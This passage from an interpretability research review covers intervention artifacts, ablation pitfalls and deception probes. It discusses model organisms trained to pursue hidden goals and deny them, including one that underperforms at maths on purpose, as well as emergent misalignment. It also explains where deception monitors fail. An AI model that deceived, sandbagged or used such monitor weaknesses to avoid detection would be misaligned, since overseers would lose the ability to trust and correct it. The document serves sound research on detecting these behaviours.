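Copying a value from a real prompt can also produce an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point up to 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. They found that three common intervention methods produce activations unlike the natural ones. This is harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate a pathway the model does not normally use.

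Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that stay inactive on every test prompt but can respond to unusual activations. They could then switch these pathways off to see which interventions had relied on them.

Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did not detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such measures had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because those interventions tended to look more natural than the others.

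Liu and Chen got better results with a downstream check, which limited later neurons to the range they show in normal runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

The risk depends on the type of intervention. Some methods train a direction until swapping it produces the expected answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the detectable kind, 81% to 100% of these trained directions' successes depended mostly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted type of trained direction on a verb-agreement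 task. Copying values from real prompts is therefore safer than using trained directions, although checking for neurons outside their normal range cannot rule out unusual combinations of values.

### Weak effects that hide a cause

A small effect can also mislead, because other components may offset the change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the activation of these neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how later components responded:

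contribution of a later component = its own part + γ × λ

λ is 1 when the main neurons have their normal value and −1 when they have the opposite value. If γ is negative, the component pushes against the main neurons and is called a counterweight. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded with a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. That share is not representative, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth.

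The response was nearly linear. If the later components had switched on only after damage, their response should have stayed flat at first and then risen. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the counterweights already opposed the main neurons in the unmodified model, and that ablation removes what they opposed.

Suppose the toy model had a counterweight that subtracts 0.8R from the output. Y would then be 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.0. Removing R would also remove the counterweight's 1.2, so Y would fall by only 1.8. This is R's correct total effect, but it understates R's direct contribution of 3.0.

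Near-duplicate features can also hide a cause, because when one copy is ablated, the others can still produce the effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model may also read the same information from more than one token. An evaluator should therefore also ablate the copies together. In the second half of the two-way test, if the decision has two copies, changing only one may leave every other consequence in place and make that copy look like a restatement.

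Before calling a feature a by-product, the evaluator should also measure its effect on later tokens, because a feature that doesn't affect the prediction of the next token may help predict a later one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates a feature's influence on the current prediction from its influence on later ones.

Finally, ablation can test a feature only when the feature is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model where the true concepts were known. The model sometimes stored two concepts as opposite directions on the same line, and the matching SAE feature switched on for only one of them. Ablating the feature had exactly zero effect on the other concept, but steering it changed that concept strongly. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 features that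 seemed to match a concept never switched on when that concept was present.

### Effects that depend on other components

Changing one component at a time can also miss how two components interact, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains. When a researcher patches an upstream component, the downstream one recomputes its value, and when they patch the downstream component, the upstream one keeps its normal value. Neither experiment shows what happens if the upstream component changes but the downstream one doesn't change in response.

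In the toy model, we could add this term to the equation for Y:

(A − 1) × (R − A − 0.5)

The term is zero in every row of the table at the start of this section, because either A is 1 or R equals A + 0.5. The table would therefore be the same without it. But if we set A to zero and hold R at 1.5, the term is −1, so Y is 2.0 instead of 3.0. A rescue test creates this combination, which is a good reason to run one in addition to separate ablations.

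Kadu and colleagues measured how visible such interactions are in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components together. But interactions that are hard to see may be small. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence, changing an upstream attention head altered the effect of a later one by only 2.6% in the median run. They treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests that single patches describe that part of the circuit fairly well.

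### Components that every task needs

Ablating a component can destroy an answer because almost everything the model does depends on that component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they used two attribution methods to find a circuit, a small set of components that matter for the task. They compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average lost by ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

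| Units in the circuit | Share of a circuit that recurs across examples of the task | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Each pair of figures gives the results for the two attribution methods. Circuits of whole heads and blocks were stable across examples, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

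The choice of attribution method also mattered a great deal. The circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap score of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks scored 0.56.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Ablating one of these might well stop the model from answering "Austin", but it might also stop it from adding two numbers. An evaluator can check this by repeating the ablation on unrelated prompts. If the model fails on those too, it uses the component for more than this task, and losing the answer is not evidence that the component represented a reason for choosing Austin.

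## Probes that read the outcome from the text

Intervening on single features is slow, so an overseer who wants to monitor for deception during ordinary use will usually train a probe on transcripts labelled deceptive or honest. If the probe reads activations from after the model has answered, those activations contain information about the words in the answer. Suppose most lies in the training data are denials and most honest answers are admissions. A probe that detects denials will then score very well using only information that is already in the transcript.

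Access to activations does not solve this by itself, because a model computes its activations from the text it receives. A probe can reveal more than the transcript only if the model's weights contribute something a reader lacks, such as a goal acquired in training, or if the reader sees less of the input than the model does.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, an October 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes for this harder case. They avoid the question of intent and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept that a model believes something if one of three conditions holds:

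- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool call.
- The model reliably says it once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning it.

A falsehood is contextual if the transcript is enough to identify it, and introspective otherwise. For example, if a model reports that a payment went through after a tool returned an error, the falsehood is contextual. A false denial of having a hidden goal is introspective, because a reader has to know how the model was trained to tell that it is lying.

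Their training set contains 163,016 transcripts of contextual falsehoods and matching honest answers, most of them written by other models. The probe discussed below is a small transformer that reads six layers over the last user and assistant turns. In most tests, the researchers append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer themselves, and compute:

score = probe output after "Yes" − probe output after "No"

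This subtraction removes anything that raises both outputs equally, such as the topic of the conversation.

### A baseline that sees only the text

The simplest check is to train a second classifier on the same examples using only their words. If it is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond those words.

Choo, Song and colleagues ran this comparison on a different task in *Structured but Silent* (2026). They probed four open models for whether a user's request requires outside information, processing such as arithmetic, or an action that changes something in the world. They counted a prediction as correct only if all three labels were right.

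| Test set | Text-only classifiers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| 920 ordinary requests | 83.3–86.0% | 92.5–94.8% |
| 220 requests with misleading wording | 35.9–38.6% | 58.2–62.3% |

A baseline classifier that only counts words and word pairs reaches 83%, so the probes' 94% is not by itself strong evidence that the models had worked out what each request needed. One of the misleading requests describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, although the answer is in the request. The probes beat the baselines on such requests, but their own scores fell by more than 30 points, so they too depend partly on wording.

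The baseline also has to be strong. Choo and colleagues had language models check the labels from the text alone, and kept a misleading request only if its label passed, so a good enough reader could get nearly all the labels right. The probes picked up more than surface wording, but the test cannot show that they used any information beyond what a reader could get from the text.

One of the FAR.AI tests has the same limitation. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers by reading them. The researchers treat the falsehoods as introspective because they assume an overseer who has only models that share the censorship. An overseer with access to other models could identify the falsehoods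 from the text alone. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so the probes might partly be detecting the topic.

### Removing the passages that give the label away

An evaluator can also delete the passages that state or imply the label and measure the probe's accuracy again. If the accuracy falls to the level of the text baseline, the probe had been relying on the deleted passages.

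The FAR.AI elicited-belief test uses this check. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions and kept those on which it gave the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a line claiming that the answer key marked a particular option as correct. They labeled a case honest if this hint matched the model's own answer, and deceptive if it led the model to argue for a different option. They discarded every response that mentioned the answer key and removed the model's reasoning from the rest. Finally, they asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key and filled in "Yes", which is true in the honest cases and false in the deceptive ones.

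Between 197 and 601 questions remained per model. With a threshold set on other data, the probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest answers in the larger models. In the two models with the fewest active parameters, it wrongly flagged at least 20% of the honest answers.

In the models tested with and without their reasoning, every AUC rose when the researchers left the reasoning in. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of deceptive cases but in only 60% to 74% of honest ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting the hint there.

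The visible answers can still help identify which responses the hint changed. In one example, a model consistently gives the correct answer to a question about the Stone Age, then argues for a wrong one when the hint points to it. A reader who knows some archaeology could guess which response had changed. Most answers that a model gives ten times out of ten are probably correct, so a probe that detects factual errors might do well on this test. A harder version would use questions that the model consistently gets wrong without a hint, with hints that point to the correct answer. An error detector would then pick the responses that the hint had not changed.

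### The same text with different labels

If two transcripts have the same text but different labels, a probe that only reads text must give them the same score, so its AUC over many such pairs will be 0.5. Because a model produces identical activations on identical inputs, the transcripts in each pair must come from models with different weights or differ in a part of the input that does not reveal the label.

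Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. Each was a version of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of them recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users who ask about renting processors. The main test compared its denials of promoting Bird Labs, which are lies, with honest denials from an organism that has a different goal. With the reasoning removed, the probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

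The probe was not trained on these denials, so it could not have learned which organism was which. Still, two sets of weights could produce different scores for some unrelated reason. A second test rules this out by comparing each organism's denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it does not have. This keeps the weights the same, though the topics differ. The table gives the probe's AUC for each organism. The last column comes from a separate experiment, discussed below, in which the organism displays its hidden behaviour before denying it.

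| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Model's own answer | Probe, after a visible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
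| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The Bird Labs organism also allows a comparison with the same weights and the same question. It has the goal only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. For a user on the free tier, it behaves like the original model, so the same denial is true. Changing this one word in the system prompt reduced the share of denials that the probe flagged from 94% to 2%.

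On the free tier, however, the probe's scores separated denials about Bird Labs from denials of other goals with an AUC of 75%, although all of these denials were true. A probe that responded only to falsehood would have had an AUC of about 50%. The difference might come from the wording of the questions or from a trace of the goal that remains active on the free tier.

The organisms also worded their own denials. A text-only classifier trained on the two sets of denials would show whether small differences in wording reveal the label. A stricter test would put exactly the same denial into both transcripts.

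The "model's own answer" column needs no probe. It ranks cases by how strongly the model leans towards answering "No" when asked whether it responded truthfully:

self-report = log-probability of "No" − log-probability of "Yes"

Self-report had a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The probe may therefore be partly measuring how inclined the model is to admit the lie, which is close to an output feature for the follow-up question. The two signals cannot be identical, though, because self-report does far better on the model organisms that assume the user's gender.

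### Readings taken before the conduct begins

A probe applied at the last token of the prompt cannot read a statement that the model has not yet written. If a probe predicts the outcome well after the model states it, but does no better before then than a text-only classifier given the prompt, the probe was probably reading the statement.

An early probe may also do poorly because the model has not yet decided, since some decisions form only during the reasoning. Even an accurate early probe needs to be compared with a text baseline. Choo and colleagues probed at this early point, and their word-counting baseline still got most of the labels right.

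The FAR.AI tests described here read the activations after the denial, because they use a follow-up question. Removing the reasoning also means that the model has to process the shortened transcript afresh. The probe therefore reads what the model represents when it rereads its denial, which may differ from the state that produced the denial. Asking two organisms about the same goal and reading the activations at the end of the question would combine this check with the previous one, because the text would be identical and neither organism would have said anything yet.

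### Earlier failures on hidden goals

Seven of the eight organisms come from the UK AI Security Institute, where probes had done much worse in tests on them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models they had prompted to lie and on models they had trained to hide something. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and is 0.5 at chance. The median for a probe that averages its score over the model's answer fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The median for a second probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

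Part of this failure comes from the thresholds. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained organisms, meaning they scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.94 on their versions of the seven organisms. For this comparison they left the reasoning in, and they had kept only lies whose reasoning reveals the hidden goal, so the probe may have been reading the goal from the text. When they removed the reasoning and added the follow-up question, the median for the same seven was 0.90, still well above 0.75. The larger probe explains some of the improvement, since simple one-layer probes trained on the FAR.AI data reached 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers. The two studies also used different questions and training data,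 so the cause of the remaining difference is unclear.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results from giving an auditor access to a model's internals, though Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite it as a case where such access gave no uplift. None of the tools it tested was a deception probe. An AI agent tried to discover the hidden behaviours of 56 models, with or without tools such as SAEs and steering. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by almost four points. The best tool overall used only text. It had a second model write many openings for the target to continue, and raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

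### Disputed labels

A probe can also score badly because the labels are wrong. The probe's AUC was only 0.63 on the organism that underperforms at maths, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this organism does not fully believe it has the hidden goal. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is trained to underperform, rather than that it underperforms. A separate model they used to interpret the activations also scored lowest on this organism.

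They then had the organism answer a maths problem just before the denial, so that the transcript included an example of its underperformance. The AUC rose to 0.93, and they conclude that the probe works once the model believes it has the goal. But the example also changes the text that the probe reads. A poor answer followed by a denial of underperforming is close to a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on. The AUC also rose for every other organism, including those whose beliefs were not in doubt, as we would expect if the example helped the probe directly. A text-only baseline on these transcripts would help to separate the two explanations.

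If we take a low score to mean that the model did not believe its goal, and a high score to mean that the probe works, no result can count against the probe. Evidence for the belief must therefore come from outside the probe. Cooney and colleagues found that their maths model organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of problems unlike those in their training. This suggests that the organisms had learned more than a set phrase, but it doesn't show what they represented while denying it.

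Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie detectors is partly circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore tend to contain only lies that some method can already detect. Cooney's team relied on the model's written reasoning to select their own examples, which favours any detector that reads that reasoning.

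Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raised three further doubts about such labels. A false answer may be a trained reflex, as when a model learns to answer wrongly if the user is called Alice. It may also be role-play. When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent hiding a security breach, the model replied with stage directions, as if writing fiction. Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

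Researchers who look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent don't have to establish the model's motive, but they still have to establish what it believes. According to Smith and colleagues, labels taken from the model's written reasoning mark all unspoken deception as honest, so a probe that only detects explicit talk of deceiving would look perfect when scored against those labels.

### From detection to explanation

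If the labels are right and a probe passes all four checks, it reads something that the text does not supply, but which may have played no part in the conduct. Smith and colleagues note that a deception feature could be causally important or just a "side product". Their example is a feature that separates true statements from false ones, whoever made them, which would be useful in a lie detector even if it had no role in producing the lie. A probe on the toy model's by-product S would also pass the checks.

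Choo and colleagues did not intervene to test whether their models use what the probes read. Sheshadri and colleagues intervened with a related kind of direction, computed from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. When they added it to the activations, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Although the direction separated honest from dishonest responses, adding it seems to have made the models more willing to confess without making their confessions true.

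## Correcting the ranking, with a published case

Once the tests have shown which features restate the decision, an evaluator still needs a ranking that credits the features that cause it. The table shows the results of several corrections on the toy model, where the output score to explain is 3.2. A dash means the variable cannot receive credit.

| Correction | A | B | R | S | Main cost or weakness |
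|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (total effects on Y) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | R ranks first |
| Only features before the cut-off, direct effects | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | Misses influence that passes through R |
| Only features before the cut-off, total effects | 2.2 | 1.0 | – | – | Needs a reliable cut-off |
| Decision as the target instead of the logit | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Needs a way to read the decision |
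| Contrast between two outcomes of one prompt | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | Does not remove R |
| Output features as one node, traced backwards | 2.2 | 1.0 | route | – | Needs a fairly complete graph |

### Crediting earlier features with their total effects

Restricting credit to features before the cut-off is not enough, because the direct effects of A and B are only 0.2 and 0. Their total effects are 2.2 and 1.0, or 69% and 31% of the score, which is close to their true shares of the decision.

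These percentages should be shares of the whole output score, not of the listed features' total. If the SAE had no feature for B, A's 2.2 would still be 69% of 3.2, and a reader would see that 31% is unexplained. As a share of the listed features' total, A would be 100% and would seem to explain the whole score.

Total effects add up this way only in a linear model. In the version of the toy model where the decision levels off, the output is 2.19, but removing A lowers it by 0.67 and removing B by 0.06. Either piece of evidence alone produces most of the output, so the two separate effects add up to only a third of it, while removing both lowers it by the full 2.19. The evaluator should therefore also measure the joint effect of the top features, which takes additional runs.

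Output features should come off the list of candidate causes but stay in the account of how the decision reached the output. Deleting R from the toy model's graph would leave only the bypass, which carries 6% of the score.

Deleting features that seem to restate the decision can also remove a real cause of it. On the Dallas prompt, *ADAG* found a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the first token of capital cities. Switching off that group made "Texas" the model's top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group instead lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The capital-cities group looks like an output feature, but it is also why the model named a capital and not the state, so an evaluator who had deleted it could not have explained that choice.

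### Explaining the decision instead of the logit

The target of an attribution method can be any number the model computes, not just a logit. In a language model, an evaluator rarely has access to the decision D itself, but can use a probe for D as the target. A feature that restates the decision can also be a useful target, even though it is a poor candidate for a cause. In the toy model, for example, the by-product S would work because everything in it except a little noise comes from D.

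Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, apply this idea to concepts. They train a linear probe for a concept and build an attribution graph with the probe's score as the target:

probe score = concept direction · activation

In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark, and the model predicts that the platform "removed" something. A graph for a toxicity probe can show how the model recognised the remark as toxic, which a graph for the word "removed" does not. They read the probe at the layer where its average score rises most in a single step, which is a rough way to choose a cut-off.

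For each prompt they built one graph for the probe and one for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features ablated | Toxicity score (normally 102.5) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (normally 41.9) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
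| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The features that explain a word can be largely separate from those that explain a concept, although truthfulness shows more overlap. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the toxicity result held, but ablating the probe-only features hardly changed the truthfulness score. Some of the separation may also come from the order of the layers, because a feature above the probe's layer cannot change the probe's score, even if it changes the token.

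Ablating the probe-only features removed more than half of the toxicity score but changed the next word on 0% of prompts, so that part of the signal did not decide the word. A graph for a concept explains why the model represented the concept, but an evaluator who wants to explain an outcome has to show separately that the outcome depends on the concept.

A probe can also introduce its own leak. Palit and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish multi-step reasoning questions from questions that need only recall. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. It fires on binary comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it seems to detect the reasoning dataset's question format. In the sentiment graphs, the most informative feature fired almost equally on positive and negative prompts. Evaluators who use a probe as the target should therefore audit it first.

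### Contrasting two outcomes of the same prompt

When the software picks tokens at random, a model can give two different answers to the same prompt. Explaining the difference between them removes whatever supports both equally. The activations on the prompt are identical in the two runs, so the score of a feature on a prompt token is approximately:

contrast score = (activation − baseline) × slope of (log-probability of outcome 1 − log-probability of outcome 2)

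Swapping the two outcomes reverses every sign but leaves the order by size unchanged. Readers therefore can't tell from the order which answer the software drew, although they can with class-dependent scores.

R still scores 3.0 if Y is the difference between two logits, so a contrast does not remove output features. But a contrast favours prompts on which the model is undecided, where R tends to score less. With A at 1 and B at −2.2 in the toy model, both outcomes are equally likely, and R contributes only −0.2 while A and B contribute 2.2 and −2.2. This reduction in R's score requires the model to be undecided at the baseline too. If the baseline strongly favours one outcome, even a tie is a large change from it, and R accounts for most of that change.

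Using pairs narrows the conclusion, because prompts on which the model always behaves the same way produce no pairs. Those prompts may be the ones that worry an overseer most.

### Grouping output features and tracing behind them

An attribution graph may contain dozens of features that promote the chosen token. Merging them into one labelled node keeps them from filling the top of the list, and the evaluator can then follow the edges into that node. For the toy model, the explanation becomes:

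3.2 = 3.0 through the output node (2.0 from A and 1.0 from B) + 0.2 directly from A

Patel and colleagues built part of this into their automatic labelling, which merges "say X" features only with each other. The labelling usually found a separate group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the right capital less probable and doubling the group made it more probable, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. But the procedure sorts features by their descriptions, without using their layers, positions or connections, so someone still has to trace the edges.

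Descriptions can also mislead, because a feature that fires on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt might detect the word "is" or promote the word that comes next. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, distinguish the two by running each feature on a handful of related prompts. One feature fired on "is", "the" and "as" in different prompts, but always just before "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)". Their rules sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in one Dallas graph into eight groups, three of which were output groups.

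They tested the groups by suppressing those for one US state and amplifying those for another. The model switched to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 4.2% when the features were chosen only for their high influence in the graph and 0.7% when they were chosen at random. Each figure counts the best result from several combinations and strengths. One of those combinations changes only the features for the answer itself, so pushing the model directly towards saying "Sacramento" would count as a success. Swapping only the state features would give an evaluator better evidence of the reasons behind the model's answer.

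Scoring features as a set is another way to bring the causes back into the ranking. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordering of components so that the model keeps its answer when only the top ones run normally and the rest take their values from a contrasting prompt. On a public benchmark for locating circuits, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95.

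An output feature kept alone does badly under this test because it recomputes its value from inputs that have changed. If the contrasting case sets every variable in the toy model to zero, keeping only R gives an output of 0, while keeping A, D and R gives 2.2. A good ordering must therefore include a path back to the evidence. The method's drawbacks are that it needs matched prompts and training, which took 5,000 steps in some of the tests.

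### OpenAI's study of misaligned answers

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), published by OpenAI on 1 December 2025, uses two of these corrections. Dupre la Tour and Mossing looked for the features behind emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Their model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They sampled it on the same prompts until they had 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one aligned completion. In a second case study, they collected 148 pairs from a different model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

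For each feature and each token of the prompt, they computed:

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at that token and ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The gradient g measures how the loss on the completion changes with the activation, and a lower loss means a more probable completion. Suppose the activation along d is 2 units above average. If each extra unit lowers the loss on the misaligned completion by 0.5, the score for that completion is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If each unit lowers the loss on the aligned completion by 0.1, its score is 0.2, and the difference between the two scores is 0.8.

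Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these differences over prompt tokens and pairs, and kept the top 100 features from SAEs that typically have about 2 million. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature, away from the behaviour in the misaligned model and towards it in the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the answers in the misalignment experiment. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than of those chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger.

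The same feature ranked highest by attribution in both case studies. It was also the strongest feature for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive and extreme text, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

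#### What the design rules out

Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not discuss whether their top features cause the model's choice or restate it, so the assessment that follows is this report's own.

Their design has two important safeguards. It scores features on prompt tokens only, which excludes prefix features because no feature can get credit for responding to the model's own answer. It also uses pairs of completions, which removes whatever makes both more likely. Together, these safeguards rule out features that restate which answer the model went on to give. The same prompt led to both kinds of answer, so the model could not have settled on one while reading it. A feature on the prompt may still reflect how far the model leans towards misalignment.

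Sampling the completions from the model itself also helps, for a reason that the probabilities make clear:

log P(completion) = log P(misaligned answer) + log P(this wording, given a misaligned answer)

Suppose a feature affects only the wording, and 70% of misaligned answers are loud while the rest are calm. If each unit of the feature adds 1 to the log-odds of a loud answer, its slope is 0.3 when the sampled answer is loud and −0.7 when it is calm. The average slope is zero, because 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With enough samples, the score therefore reflects only the feature's effect on whether the answer is misaligned. But 35 pairs are few when there are millions of features, so some wording features could still reach the top 100 by chance, and the steering experiment is a useful check on them.

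#### Choice or wording

Other highly ranked features in the first case study have "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral" as their nearest tokens. A leakage audit would flag them, but they come from a middle layer, where a feature for fraud may represent the idea as well as promote the word. They might make the model more likely to give harmful advice. Or the model might already be likely to give it for some other reason, and these features might only make the related words more likely.

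Steering towards or away from the behaviour does not separate the two, just as changing either D or R moves Y in the toy model. The comparison between the two lists of 100 has the same weakness. Features with high output scores are the best for steering, so a list with more successful steering features could just contain more output features.

Grading adds to the difficulty because the grades are based on the text of the answer. A feature that makes any answer sound incendiary may raise the misalignment grade without changing what the model recommends. A companion study, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, gives some reason to take this seriously. It examined features that became less active after training on bad advice, and listed the ten that best restored aligned behaviour when amplified. Several relate to giving advice or answering questions, but one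 fires on grief-filled notices, another on quotes in official announcements, and a third on legal and financial jargon. These three seem more related to tone or genre than to reasons for giving good advice. All but the strongest of the ten made the answers less coherent, which may have affected the grades.

The agreement between the two case studies also has more than one explanation. The provocative feature might cause both hostile answers and excessive validation. Or it might be an output feature common to both, if the model expresses both in emphatic language. "Say a capital" is likewise active for every state, and it does not explain why the model chose a particular capital.

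These scores explain why one model gave a misaligned answer rather than an aligned one, but not why training made it misaligned, since a feature could rank highly and be just as active in the original model. Activation differences address that question more directly, but they also need sorting. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), 7% to 27% of features changed after fine-tuning, and most features concerned things like conversation structure or single tokens. Prompt structure dominated the early layers and output structure the later ones. Features clearly related to behaviour, such as manipulation and sarcasm, stood out most in the middle layers, which supports OpenAI's choice of layer.

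#### Tests that would separate them

Four experiments could show whether the provocative feature affects the choice or only the wording:

- Ask for the choice in neutral form. The evaluator writes two pieces of health advice in the same flat style, one of them harmful, and has the steered model pick one by letter, with the letters in random order. If the feature affects the choice, the model should pick the harmful advice more often. If it only prepares angry wording, the picks should stay about the same.
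- Steer on the prompt only. The companion study steered at every token. If the attribution study did the same, a feature could have acted on each word as the model wrote it, although its score came from the prompt. Switching the steering off before the answer begins would test the tokens that the score covers.
- Match the tone. Among the sampled completions, the evaluator pairs calm misaligned answers with calm aligned ones and recomputes the scores. If the feature drops far down the list, it probably owed much of its rank to tone.
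- Trace the effect of steering through later features. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a way to do this. It takes the difference in the target with and without steering and divides it among later features, averaging over a range of steering strengths. An effect that runs mostly through features for harsh words would point to wording.

The letter test is the most informative, because it measures a consequence of the choice that harsh vocabulary should not affect. It is a version of the two-way test and needs only one token of output. If the provocative feature failed this test, it could still help to detect or reduce aggressive answers. But if an overseer suppressed it, the model might still give the same harmful advice in politer language.

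### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator's claim should match the kind of evidence behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels. Associational evidence, such as a probe's accuracy, shows that two things go together. Interventional evidence, such as the result of steering or patching, shows that changing one thing changes the other under the tested conditions. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. By this standard, successful steering along a direction shows a way to control a behaviour, but it does not prove that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

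In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half the claims used language that could suggest stronger evidence than the method supplied. This figure is rough because AI models labelled the claims, and in a standardised rerun the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The definitions are also inconsistent, since "encodes" counts as a claim of the strongest kind in the coding rules but as a claim of association in the paper's checklist.

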